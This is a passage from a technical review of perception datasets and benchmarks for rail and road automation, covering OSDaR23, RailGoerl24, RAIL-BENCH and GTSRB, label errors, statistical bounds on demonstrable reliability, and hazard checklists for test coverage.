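OSDaR23 suggests a split into training, validation and test data, but eight of the 15 test clips come from the same recording as a training clip. This happened because the team cut 21 recordings into 45 clips and then split the clips. GTSRB avoids this weakness by keeping all pictures of one sign together. One of the eight test clips is from a site where the OSDaR23 team staged a fire, and two other clips of that site are in the training data. A program that detects the flames in the test clip may only have learned what this particular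 fire looks like.

Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues acknowledge that they chose no specific operational design domain (ODD) and that their dataset has no damaged infrastructure or slipping loads on passing trains. They also call for recordings of unusual and critical events, which a measuring train rarely encounters.

### Actors on a test track

Such events can be staged. For *RailGoerl24*, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) filmed amateur actors at a rail test centre in Görlitz on a single day in April 2024. The actors ranged from children to elderly people, and some were pregnant or had difficulty walking. They appeared with and without warning jackets, alone and in groups. One lay on the track and another wore a kangaroo costume. Earlier open datasets had no one lying on the rails, so *RailGoerl24* helps test whether a detector depends on people being upright.

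The recording conditions varied much less than the people did. All the recordings come from one site, and none were made at night. The train always moved away from the actors for their safety, so they get smaller in the video instead of larger. The dataset's makers say the footage therefore can't represent a train moving forwards for a program that relies on motion over several frames. This limitation doesn't affect programs that judge single frames.

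The camera is another limit, at least for main lines. Its pictures are 1,920 pixels wide with a horizontal view of 85.7 degrees, so a standing adult would be about 18 pixels tall at 100 metres and about six at 300 metres. The train in Tagiew's earlier calculation needed 652 metres to brake from 130 km/h. RailGoerl24 can therefore test whether a program recognises unusual people at close range, which may be enough for a slow tram, but it can hardly test detection at the distance a fast train needs.

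The makers left the actors' faces unblurred, with their consent. If every person in the training images has a blurred face, a network may learn to look for the blur and miss people without it. Researchers call such a network a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. Faces in OSDaR23 are blurred, which could in principle inflate scores for detecting people there. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, which is probably small for people so far away that their faces are only a pixel or two wide.

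Some newer rail benchmarks reuse existing scenes. RailVQA has 20,000 questions about single images and 1,168 about short videos, such as what the driver should do next. Zhang and colleagues took all the images from RailSem19 and RailGoerl24, and a large language model wrote the questions and answers. People checked all the video items and a sample of 1,000 image items, of which more than 95 percent passed. Good results on RailVQA and on RailSem19 would both draw on the same 8,500 scenes.

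More rail data exists outside the public sets. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (2026) presents 88.2 minutes of annotated recordings that Deutsche Bahn's network company provides on request. *D7.4* (2025), from the European rail automation project R2DATO, describes eight carefully annotated scenes with just over 200 frames, some in bad weather. When the project released its open dataset, its *D7.6* (2026) still described the rail sector as short of open, standardised data on rare, safety-critical events.

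### Signals without their meaning

A driver has to see a signal, read it and know whether it applies to the track the train is on. The rail scores mostly measure whether a program can see the signal. OSDaR23 has boxes around signals but doesn't label their states or link signals to tracks. RAIL-BENCH requires a box and the class name "signal", so a program that finds every signal could get full marks on this task even if it reads every red light as green.

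FRSign labels the states of French signals, but signals differ between countries in shape, colour and placement, so a good score on French signals is weak evidence of how well a system will read German ones. Many automated trains will receive the same information by radio, so for them reading signals by camera matters less than finding obstacles.

### Errors in the reference labels

Freund, Naumann and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations*, used a program to check the published labels of OSDaR23, which people had already checked by hand. The program applies nine rules to detect errors such as a person taller than three metres, a left rail to the right of the right rail, or a railway track that extends into the sky. It found 35,931 errors among 1,651,208 labels and attributes, or 2.18 percent. The researchers then reviewed the detected errors themselves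 and confirmed at least 96 percent of them for every rule, and all of them for six of the rules.

Many of these errors, such as a missing track number or a mast described differently in two camera views, would hardly affect a detector's score. Others could matter, as when an annotator labelled the track ahead of the train as a person.

The program checks only the label files, not the images. It can find a label that breaks a rule, but not a person on the track whom an annotator failed to label. So the 2.18 percent figure is not an estimate of the total error rate, and it excludes omissions like this, which would do the most harm in a safety test.

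Drafting labels by machine could make such omissions more common. In RailGoerl24, an algorithm drafted the boxes and people corrected them, which saved up to 60 percent of the manual work. A reviewer who starts from a draft may well overlook a faint figure that the algorithm missed, and the test set would then lack labels for the people who are hardest to detect.

### RAIL-BENCH

RAIL-BENCH, which Bätz and colleagues first presented in April 2026, gives rail researchers a common test like the one GTSRB gave road researchers. It has five tasks: detecting objects, finding rails, segmenting vegetation, tracking people through a video, and estimating the train's own motion. The object and rail tasks have 2,500 images, including 500 test images whose labels are unpublished.

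The makers took more images from complicated scenes, such as stations, level crossings and places with track workers. This makes the test demanding with few images, but the failure rate on the test set does not estimate the failure rate on any actual line.

The object-detection tests used two detectors that other researchers had trained on COCO, a general-purpose image set, before and after further training on the rail images. The table gives the AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. COCO has no classes for the two kinds of pole.

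| Class | DINO-DETR, COCO only | YOLO11L, with rail training | DINO-DETR, with rail training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 54.5 | 58.7 | 71.2 |
| Catenary pole | 0.0 | 39.9 | 51.7 |
| Train | 34.7 | 43.9 | 48.4 |
| Road vehicle | 31.5 | 32.0 | 45.5 |
| Signal | 14.9 | 26.7 | 35.1 |
| Signal pole | 0.0 | 19.7 | 21.2 |
| Bicycle | 11.2 | 4.4 | 15.3 |

Training on rail data helped DINO-DETR detect even people, although COCO already has many images of them. Bätz and colleagues suggest that this reflects a distribution shift, because people look different when seen from a train. A detector that does well on roads may not do as well on a railway.

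The 71.2 for people is the most relevant number for safety. It is an AP score, which combines misses with false alarms over all thresholds, so it does not mean that the detector misses 29 percent of people. It also covers all 8,785 people labelled in the 2,500 images, not only those on the track. One image has 71 people. Because the set includes so many stations, people waiting on platforms probably make up a large share. A detector that finds them reliably could miss a single worker crouching between the rails with little effect on its score.

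Object size has a large effect on scores. RAIL-BENCH's *Object Detection* defines three levels of difficulty. The easy level counts only objects that are less than a quarter hidden and whose boxes have an area of at least 50 by 50 pixels. The hard level counts every object. Averaged over classes and ten IoU thresholds, the best detector scores 39.6 on the easy level and 20.8 on the hard one. RAIL-BENCH ranks entries by the hard level, which is the better choice for judging safety because small boxes mostly belong to distant objects, and a train has to react to those.

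Even the hard level leaves out some objects, because annotators could mark an object to be ignored if they were unsure what it was. They could also draw a single box around a dense group. Both are reasonable ways to keep a ranking fair, but on a real line, a dark shape that even a careful annotator can't identify may still be a reason to brake.

The other tasks use less data. The test of tracking people has four clips, each 18 to 25 seconds long, of trains approaching busy stations. The test of estimating the train's own motion uses only daylight recordings. The RAIL-BENCH terms of use restrict all the data to non-commercial research and teaching, so a manufacturer would have to ask the owners of the recordings for permission to use the images as evidence for a product.

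### Measuring how well a program finds the rails

An object is an obstacle only if it is in the train's way, so an obstacle-detection system must determine where the rails go. Because a rail may curve across the whole picture, a box describes it poorly. Annotators and programs instead mark each rail as a polyline, a chain of short straight lines.

Measures from road research often allow a fixed error in pixels. This works badly for rails because each pixel covers a greater width farther from the camera. The outer edges of the two rails are about 1.6 metres apart. If the track is 800 pixels wide at the bottom of the picture and 16 pixels wide in the distance, an error of 10 pixels is 2 centimetres on the near track and a metre on the far track. A program could therefore place a distant rail a metre to the side and still get full credit, even though that is the distance at which it is most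 important to tell whether a person is beside the track or on it.

Bätz and colleagues instead set the margin as a share of the track's width at each height in the image. At 10 percent, the margin is roughly 16 centimetres, according to RAIL-BENCH's *Rail Track Detection*, which in the example is 80 pixels nearby and 1.6 pixels far away.

The new measure, LineAP, divides all true and predicted rails into segments 2 percent of the image width long. A predicted segment matches a true one if it passes within a set margin of the true segment's centre and their directions differ by less than 10 degrees. Each segment can match only once. The rest of the calculation works like ordinary AP, with predictions taken in order of confidence. The final score is the average of the LineAP values for margins of 3, 5, 7, 10 and 20 percent.

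However, the margin is never less than 5 pixels, so this minimum replaces a 10 percent margin wherever the track is less than 50 pixels wide. On the 16-pixel track, it allows an error of half a metre, three times the 16 centimetres that 10 percent would allow. That is still half the error allowed by the fixed 10-pixel margin, and labels can hardly be accurate to a pixel or two at that range. But LineAP still allows the largest physical errors on the most distant rails.

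The benchmark also uses an older type of measure, ChamferAP, which accepts or rejects each predicted rail as a whole. The program YOLinO has the best LineAP, at 59.2, but a ChamferAP of only 21.5. It finds short pieces of rail accurately but often fails to join them correctly. Another program, CLRNet, has a LineAP of 55.8 and a ChamferAP of 35.4, the best average of the two measures. YOLinO's accurate pieces might be enough for keeping a map up to date. But to determine which track a train will follow through a junction, a program must also join the pieces correctly, and neither program is close to doing this reliably.

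### Plants between the rails

The vegetation task has the clearest case of a rail score that hides a gap. RAIL-BENCH's *Vegetation Segmentation* separates low plants from high ones at about 20 centimetres. Bätz and colleagues trained three networks on RailSem19, which mostly labels plants on the track as track, and separately on their own labels, which mark those plants as vegetation. The table gives the IoU (in percent) for low plants on the RAIL-BENCH test images.

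| Network | RailSem19 training, whole image | RailSem19 training, between the rails | RAIL-BENCH training, whole image | RAIL-BENCH training, between the rails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B2 | 39.9 | 8.2 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| Mask2Former | 42.6 | 3.6 | 52.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 41.4 | 0.1 | 52.5 | 39.9 |

After training on RailSem19, DeepLabV3+ scored 41.4 percent for low plants over the whole image but 0.1 percent between the rails. The model had correctly learned the label policy, under which almost nothing between the rails is labelled as low plants.

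This barely changes the whole-image score because the strip between the rails is a small part of the picture. Suppose 300 of a picture's 10,000 low-plant pixels lie between the rails. A network that misses those 300 and labels every other pixel correctly has an IoU for low plants of 97 percent over the whole image and zero between the rails.

A model's score over the whole image can rise while its score in the area that matters, between the rails, falls. When trained only on the street scenes of Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ scored 24.4 percent for low plants over the whole image and 5.9 percent between the rails. Training on RailSem19 raised the first score by 17 points and lowered the second almost to zero. Mask2Former's scores changed in the same directions, though by less, while SegFormer-B2 improved on both. The whole-image score alone would have made the training look successful for all three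 models.

Averaging over classes hides the problem again. The benchmark ranks programs by their mean IoU across low plants, high plants and background. Between the rails, DeepLabV3+ trained on RailSem19 scored 0.1 percent for low plants and 32.9 percent for high plants. Its mean was still 44.1 percent, so its background score must have been about 99 percent.

Short grass between the rails poses little danger to a train. High plants are more serious because they can reach into the space that a train needs to pass, and the same network's score on them rose from 32.9 to 63.1 percent with the new labels. More worryingly, a label policy could create a similar blind spot for something more dangerous than grass, in a part of the image that nobody scores separately. Bätz and colleagues could find the blind spot for grass only because they had marked the rails in the same images.

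The figures for the strip between the rails come from 65 of the 110 test images. A few heavily overgrown tracks may supply most of the plant pixels, so another 65 images could give quite different values, and the ranking of the three networks on the strip means little. But after training on RailSem19, all three scored at least 30 points lower on the strip than on the whole image, and all three recovered most of that loss once the labels included plants on the track. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because it is what we would expect from the label policy.

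## How much reliability a test set can demonstrate

Even a perfect score on GTSRB would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that a program misreads no more than about one sign in 140, because the test set contains 421 physical signs. This limit comes from a short calculation that engineers and doctors use for any series of trials, such as miles driven or operations performed.

### Tests without failures

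Suppose a program misreads a share p of all signs, and a tester picks n signs at random. If failures on different signs are independent, the chance that the program reads all n correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the smaller this chance, so a clean result is evidence against large values of p. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5 percent:

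(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A program with a failure rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) would fail at least once in more than 95 percent of tests on n independent signs. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, this bound is roughly 3/n when n is more than a few dozen. For 100 signs, the exact bound is 2.95 percent and the approximation gives 3 percent.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains this "rule of three" to surgeons, citing a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If a surgeon has tried a new technique on 30 patients without a complication, the complication rate could still be nearly 10 percent.

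### Tests with failures

If the program fails k times, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5 percent:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

A computer has to solve this for p. When n is large and p is small, the bound is approximately a fixed number divided by n:

| Failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
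| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n |
| 5 | 10.5/n |
| 10 | 17.0/n |
| 68 | 83/n |

The committee of networks that won the GTSRB competition misclassified 68 of 12,630 pictures, which gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 0.66 percent on its error rate. A perfect score would give a bound of 0.024 percent, or about one picture in 4,200. Both bounds assume that the pictures are independent, which they clearly are not.

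### 12,630 pictures of 421 signs

The GTSRB test pictures come in sequences of 30 that show the same physical sign. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews why software failures tend to cluster. A program has a "failure region", the set of inputs on which it fails. Successive inputs in operation are usually similar, so once they enter this region they tend to stay there for a while. The pictures of the overexposed right-of-way diamond are a good example.

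Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered data. If n observations come in clusters of m, they carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between errors on two pictures of the same sign. It is 0 if an error on one picture makes an error on the other no more or less likely, and 1 if the program gets either all or none of a sign's pictures right. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 12,630 pictures provide as much evidence as about 815 independent ones.

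The value of ρ is unknown without error counts for each sign, but the diamond gives a rough minimum. It accounts for more than 15 percent of the committee's 68 errors, or at least 11. Even if the other 57 errors were on 57 different signs, ρ would be about 0.05. If they were concentrated on a few signs, ρ could be 0.5 or more. The table shows approximate bounds for several values of ρ.

| ρ | Equivalent independent pictures | Bound for a score of 99.46 percent | Bound for a perfect score |
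|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,630 | 0.66 percent | 0.02 percent |
| 0.05 | 5,155 | 0.74 percent | 0.06 percent |
| 0.5 | 815 | 1.2 percent | 0.37 percent |
| 1 | 421 | 1.6 percent | 0.71 percent |

Clustering raises the committee's bound from 0.66 percent to at most 1.6 percent, but it raises the bound for a perfect score thirtyfold, so it matters most for the strongest claims. A perfect score also contains no errors from which to estimate ρ, so a cautious assessor would have to count signs rather than images and use the bound of 0.71 percent.

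Even 421 may overstate the number of independent samples, because all the signs come from about ten hours of driving, and signs on one stretch of road share the same light and weather. If low sun dazzles the camera, it may spoil the images of every sign for several kilometres.

The problem is worse for rail datasets. The suggested test split of OSDaR23 has 15 clips. If a detector found everyone on the track in all 15, and each clip counted as one independent trial, the upper bound on its failure rate per scene would be 18 percent.

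### Classes with two signs

A bound for all signs together is weak evidence about a rare one. The smallest classes in GTSRB seem to have 60 test pictures, which show only two physical signs. This is consistent with *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023), which reports that some classes have more than 2,000 pictures and others only 200. At 30 pictures per sign, seven signs make 210 pictures, which leaves two of the minimum of nine signs per class for the test.

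For 60 independent pictures read without an error, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate would be 4.9 percent. For two signs read without an error, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or 78 percent. A program that fails on three out of four signs of a rare class would still have about a 6 percent chance of reading both test signs correctly. The whole group of derestriction signs seems to have twelve signs in the test, so its bound is 22 percent at best.

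A tester would need 299 different signs of one class, with no failures, to lower the bound for that class to 1 percent. If the class appeared nine times in ten hours of video, collecting that many signs at the same rate would take over 330 hours of driving. Covering all 43 classes would take at least 12,857 signs, slightly more than the number of images in the GTSRB test set.

### The committee and the best tester

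Stallkamp and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare the committee with the best human tester and published a probability of 0.014 for the gap. The test considers only the pictures that one of them got right and the other got wrong. The probability is how often chance alone would split those pictures so unevenly if the pictures were independent.

The diamond sign is enough to undermine this result. The best tester made no errors on the group of signs that includes it, so at least 11 of the pictures on which the two disagreed show this one sign. If all the other disagreements were on different signs, treating the diamond as a single cluster would raise the probability to about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With a correlation of 0.5 within every sequence, the probability would be about 0.53, so a gap of this size would be unremarkable. The committee may well be better than the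 best tester, but the test set has too few signs to show it.

The best tester's lead over the other programs is more secure, because the published probabilities are below 10⁻¹⁰ and would still be below one in 10,000 with a correlation of 0.05.

### One failure in 10,000 signs

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its system misreads at most one sign in 10,000. If a car passes 50 speed-limit signs an hour, that error rate still means one misread limit every 200 hours. To support the claim, the manufacturer needs to test the system on about 30,000 different signs without a failure, which is 71 times as many as the GTSRB test set has. With one failure, the number needed rises to about 47,000, and with ten, to about 170,000.

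Collecting this many signs is feasible. Ten hours of video yielded 2,416 labelled signs for GTSRB, so 30,000 would take roughly 125 hours at the same rate, provided the car never passed the same sign twice. Building a system that passes is much harder. A system that misreads one sign in 30,000 on average has a third of the claimed error rate, yet it would pass a 30,000-sign test without a failure only 37 percent of the time. A system with a tenth of the claimed rate would pass 74 percent of the time. The manufacturer therefore needs a system much better than the claim, or a much larger test that allows for some failures.

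The calculation gives a similar result for the driverless freight train discussed earlier. If the train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours and may miss one obstacle in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, which would take about 30 million hours in normal service. Staging the encounters would be far quicker, but the calculation requires a random sample of what trains meet, and staged encounters don't provide one.

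### From misread pictures to misread signs

The committee's error rate of 0.54 percent per picture does not determine its error rate per sign, which also depends on whether errors on pictures of the same sign are independent. In the earlier example of a majority vote over 30 pictures of each sign, if errors were independent, the chance that 16 or more pictures would be misread is about 10⁻²⁸. If the program instead misread either all the pictures of a sign or none of them, the car would misread one sign in 186, or one about every four hours at 50 signs an hour.

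How the car uses the pictures matters as much as the correlation. If it acts on any single reading, one wrong picture is enough to cause an error, so errors do more harm when they are spread across many signs. The committee's 68 errors could then affect as many as 58 of the 421 signs, or 14 percent.

An assessor therefore needs to choose a unit of testing that matches the decision the system makes. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes, and they count each decision, rather than each camera image, as a demand. They concede that successive decisions may still be connected, so independence is at best an approximation. For sign reading, the natural unit is one drive past one sign, with the tracker and any voting included in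 the test.

### Wrong labels

The bound also assumes that the labels are right. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then had people check them. They estimate that at least 3.3 percent of the labels are wrong on average. A perfect program would score 96.7 percent on a test set with 3.3 percent of its labels wrong.

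The GTSRB labels must be better than this, because the output of the top program on the leaderboard matches 99.71 percent of them. Unless that program has learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes, at most about 37 test pictures have a wrong label. The annotators also had an advantage over the programs, because they worked with the original camera images rather than the small crops. There seems to be no published audit of the GTSRB labels, although Stallkamp and colleagues found two badly drawn boxes among the committee's errors.

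A few wrong labels hardly matter for a score of 99 percent, but they matter a great deal for a claim of one failure in 10,000. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a test with 30,000 signs contains 30 wrong labels, and a perfect program would seem to fail 30 times. People can find these mistakes by inspecting every picture on which the program and the label disagree. They will miss cases where the program and the annotator made the same mistake, because those are counted as successes. Shared mistakes are most likely with signs that are hard to read, where failures are also most likely.

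Labels for whole scenes are more doubtful. *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets* (2022) shows label errors in Cityscapes (a set of street scenes) and three other datasets. Annotators overlooked some objects completely and gave others the wrong class. If nobody labelled a person, the test does not count it as an error when a detector misses that person too. The automated check of the OSDaR23 rail labels could not find such omissions.

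Some objects have no single correct label. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) replaces single labels with probabilities for objects in four datasets. One vehicle in the KITTI road benchmark has a 69 percent probability for van, 8 percent for truck and 22 percent for "can't solve". Whether a detector has failed on such a vehicle depends on how differently the car would respond to a van and a truck. A safety test could avoid many disputes over labels by scoring only the distinctions that affect the car's behaviour.

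Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change how programs ranked on the benchmarks. Noisy labels can therefore be acceptable for a competition even when they are useless for proving a low failure rate.

### Repeated use of the test set

The bound holds only for a program chosen before the tester sees any results. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a program that each misread one sign in 10,000. Each version has a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 signs without a failure. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The developer could then report that version's clean test and claim 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below one in 10,000, when the real confidence is 36 percent. In practice, versions of the same program tend to fail on the same signs, so the loss of confidence would usually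 be smaller.

A developer who knows the number of attempts can correct for them. With 20 attempts, the developer divides the permitted 5 percent by 20, which only doubles the required number of signs, from about 30,000 to about 60,000. This correction doesn't work for a public benchmark, because nobody knows how many versions researchers have tried on it.

GTSRB is particularly exposed to tuning on the test set because its website gives participants a list of all misclassified pictures along with the score, so they can see what went wrong and adjust the program. Stallkamp and colleagues intended the list to help researchers analyse errors, and it is useful for that. After more than ten years of such use, however, a high score on the same 421 signs is only weak evidence of performance on new ones. Private test labels, as in RAIL-BENCH, make tuning harder, but participants can still learn from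 repeated submissions which changes raise the score.

A safety assessor can avoid the problem by collecting new images and testing only the final program on them. The result then applies only to that version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testing that supports a reliability claim to use the same version of the software, so retraining a network would in principle mean starting the testing again.

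### A fair sample

The test images also have to represent what the system will meet in operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that software reliability can only be defined for a particular environment. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

The 0.71 percent bound for GTSRB would therefore apply only to signs recorded and selected in the same way. For other conditions, such as night or snow, the formula gives no bound because the test set contains no signs recorded in them. Experiments can measure how much accuracy falls under such conditions, but a larger test set can't make up for leaving them out.

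### Limits of proof by testing

Littlewood and Strigini examined what testing can show about software with extreme reliability requirements. Their examples include limits of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for airliners and 10⁻¹² failures per hour for a processor in urban trains.

They describe an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

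t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should expect even odds of another 1,000. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of testing. Demonstrating a failure rate with 95 percent confidence takes longer, about three divided by the rate under the rule of three. The freight-train target of 10⁻⁷ per hour would require 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years for one train, and the target for the urban train processor would require more than 300 million years.

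Fixing faults during the test doesn't remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers corrected faults as failures occurred. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing finds the frequent faults early, and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. Neural networks don't have faults in quite the same sense, but developers who retrain a network on its errors can expect a similar pattern, since the common kinds of error will appear first.

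Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars are at least this safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

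Measuring the death rate takes longer than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate the rate within 20 percent of its true value, the fleet would have to record (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years at the human rate. The required number of failures depends only on the desired precision, so a safer system needs a longer test. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough for a claim about injuries, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. They argue against relying on test drives alone to prove a low death rate before cars go on sale.

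An image test is faster than a test drive because it leaves out the empty stretches between signs or obstacles. This can save a great deal of time when demands on the system are rare, as they are for a train, but the test covers only perception.

### Adding other evidence

A safety assessor already knows something about the system before seeing the test results, perhaps from earlier versions in operation, independent tests, or the records of a careful development process. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to possible failure rates, and then update it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the failure rate is below a given limit, which the classical bound does not provide.

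A complete prior distribution is hard to justify, but conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³ and commits to nothing else. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result.

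Salako and Zhao illustrate it with an assessor who is 75 percent confident, before testing, that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The claim to be proved is one failure in 10,000. In the worst case, the remaining 25 percent of belief sits just above one in 10,000, where a test has the most trouble telling a bad system from an acceptable one. After n demands without a failure, the confidence in the claim is

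θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where θ is the prior confidence (0.75), ε is the better failure rate (10⁻⁵) and b is the claimed limit (10⁻⁴). The table applies this formula to sign reading and gives the number of signs needed for 95 percent confidence.

| Prior confidence in one failure per 100,000 signs | Signs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 32,700 |
| 75 percent | 20,500 |
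| 90 percent | 8,300 |
| 95 percent | none |

Prior evidence can considerably reduce the number of signs needed, but only if it is already strong. An assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence in the claim needs slightly more signs than the 30,000 of the classical calculation, while one who starts with 95 percent already believes the claim before the test. A perfect score on GTSRB's 421 signs would raise an assessor's confidence from 75 percent to 75.7 percent. A less pessimistic prior would give the test more weight, for instance if the assessor mostly doubted the claim because of possible failure rates of several percent.

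Opinions differ on how much prior evidence can reduce the need for testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify such confidence for complex software. They consider a development method whose n products have all succeeded. For an observer with no prior opinion, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92 percent after ten successes. This assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones and that the old ones are known to have met the target. The second condition is hard to meet for sign-reading networks, because it requires the same long record of operation that the assessor is trying to avoid.

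Doubts about independence weaken the Bayesian result too. Salako and Zhao allow for some chance that test outcomes are positively correlated, and find that confidence first rises with the number of clean tests but eventually falls, because even a good system should fail at some point. A system that fails once in 100,000 independent demands has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 300,000 without a failure. A very long run without failures therefore begins to suggest that the tests are too easy or too alike, or that the check on the answers (the labels, on an image benchmark) misses failures. The decline does not occur if the system might be completely free of faults, but nobody expects this of a network that reads signs.

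A single failure can also change the result drastically, depending on what the assessor knows about it. Salako and Muhammad consider the monitor that allows or stops a manoeuvre, which can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. In their example, the monitor fails once after a long clean run has given an assessor 95 percent confidence. If the assessor knows only that a failure occurred, a finite number of further successes restores that confidence. If the assessor also knows which kind of failure it was, confidence can drop to zero and never recover. This is because the assessor's prior allowed for the possibility that a good monitor almost never fails in that way, so in the worst case the failure rules out a good monitor. Confidence can recover only if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure. Salako and Muhammad conclude that records without such detail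 can make a system look safer than the evidence allows, even when the assessor uses them cautiously.

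## How coverage of rare conditions is judged

A larger test set can't make up for conditions it leaves out, so anyone who wants to rely on a test set has to compare its contents with the conditions the system will meet in operation. Because nobody has a full record of those conditions, people use substitutes, such as a list of hazards written by experts, a grid of conditions taken from the operational design domain (ODD), or the network's own responses. A coverage figure is always relative to the substitute used, and the same dataset can score quite differently on two substitutes.

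### Hazard checklists

Engineers in the chemical industry developed the hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) to work out how a plant could go wrong. They list the parameters of each part of the plant, such as the flow in a pipe, and combine each one with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Experts then consider what "less flow" in that pipe could mean and what would follow. By working through the guide words, they consider cases they might not have thought of otherwise.

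In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision, four years before they published RailSem19. They treat vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and reaches an observer (the camera), which passes a digital picture to an algorithm. Anything that loses information along the way counts as a hazard. They split the camera into optics and electronics and added a place for effects involving several objects, which gave seven places to look for hazards.

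These places have 52 parameters, and pairing each with 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. Some made no sense, and others suggested several hazards. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work took nine experts a year and produced 947 entries. By 2023 the published list had 1,470 entries (Zendel, 2023, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*).

The table shows how a few entries arise. The last column adapts them to road signs and rail scenes.

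| Place | Parameter | Guide word | Hazard | Possible test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Beam | Less | A narrow beam lights only half of an object | A sign half in the shadow of a bridge |
| Medium | Transparency | Less | Fog hides things more the farther away they are | A person on the track, 300 metres ahead in fog |
| Object | Reflectance | As well as | A dull surface also has a shiny part, which causes a glare spot | A speed limit with glare over one digit |
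| Several objects | Position | Spatially periodic | Similar objects in a regular row get confused | A signal post in a row of catenary poles |
| Camera | Position | Faster | The camera moves too fast, and the picture blurs | A sign close to the car on a motorway |
| Camera electronics | Exposure | Less | A short exposure loses detail in dark areas | A worker in dark clothes at a tunnel mouth |

### One entry worked into a test image

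Each entry is a prompt that a tester has to turn into a description of a picture. For the glare spot, the tester first checks that it can occur in the ODD, as it can wherever cars drive in low sun. The tester then describes the picture as exactly as possible, for example as an 80 km/h limit sign with glare over the left half of the 8. The right half looks like a 3, so a program may read the sign as 30 and brake hard on a fast road.

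If the glare is strong, the annotator can't read the sign either, so the label has to come from another frame of the same sign. The tester also has to decide which answers are acceptable. For an 80 sign, "80" is correct, "unreadable" is probably safe because another frame will follow, and "30" is a dangerous error. Finally, the test needs a frame of the same sign without glare. If the program misreads that one too, glare is not the cause.

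In the rail example, fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so a picture of a foggy platform with a passenger five metres away would hardly test this hazard. The person has to be far enough away for the fog to make a difference, but then an annotator may miss them. The tester should therefore know from measurements on site where the person stood.

### Existing datasets against the list

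Zendel and colleagues tested the checklist on stereo vision, which calculates distances from the small shift between the pictures of two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant. They ruled out 552, and for 106 they could not tell from the pictures alone whether a dataset contained the hazard. They then looked for one example of each relevant hazard in three well-known datasets. KITTI, recorded on roads, contained 76 of the 289, or 26 percent. Two sets of indoor scenes from Middlebury College contained 57 and 34.

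To test whether the hazards mattered, the researchers outlined each one and measured the errors of six stereo programs there. Error rates in the outlined areas were 1.05 to 2.23 times as high as over the whole picture. As a control, the researchers placed boxes of the same size at random, and the programs did about as well in those as on the whole picture. The experts had therefore picked out difficult areas. A tester could use the same control for signs or rail scenes.

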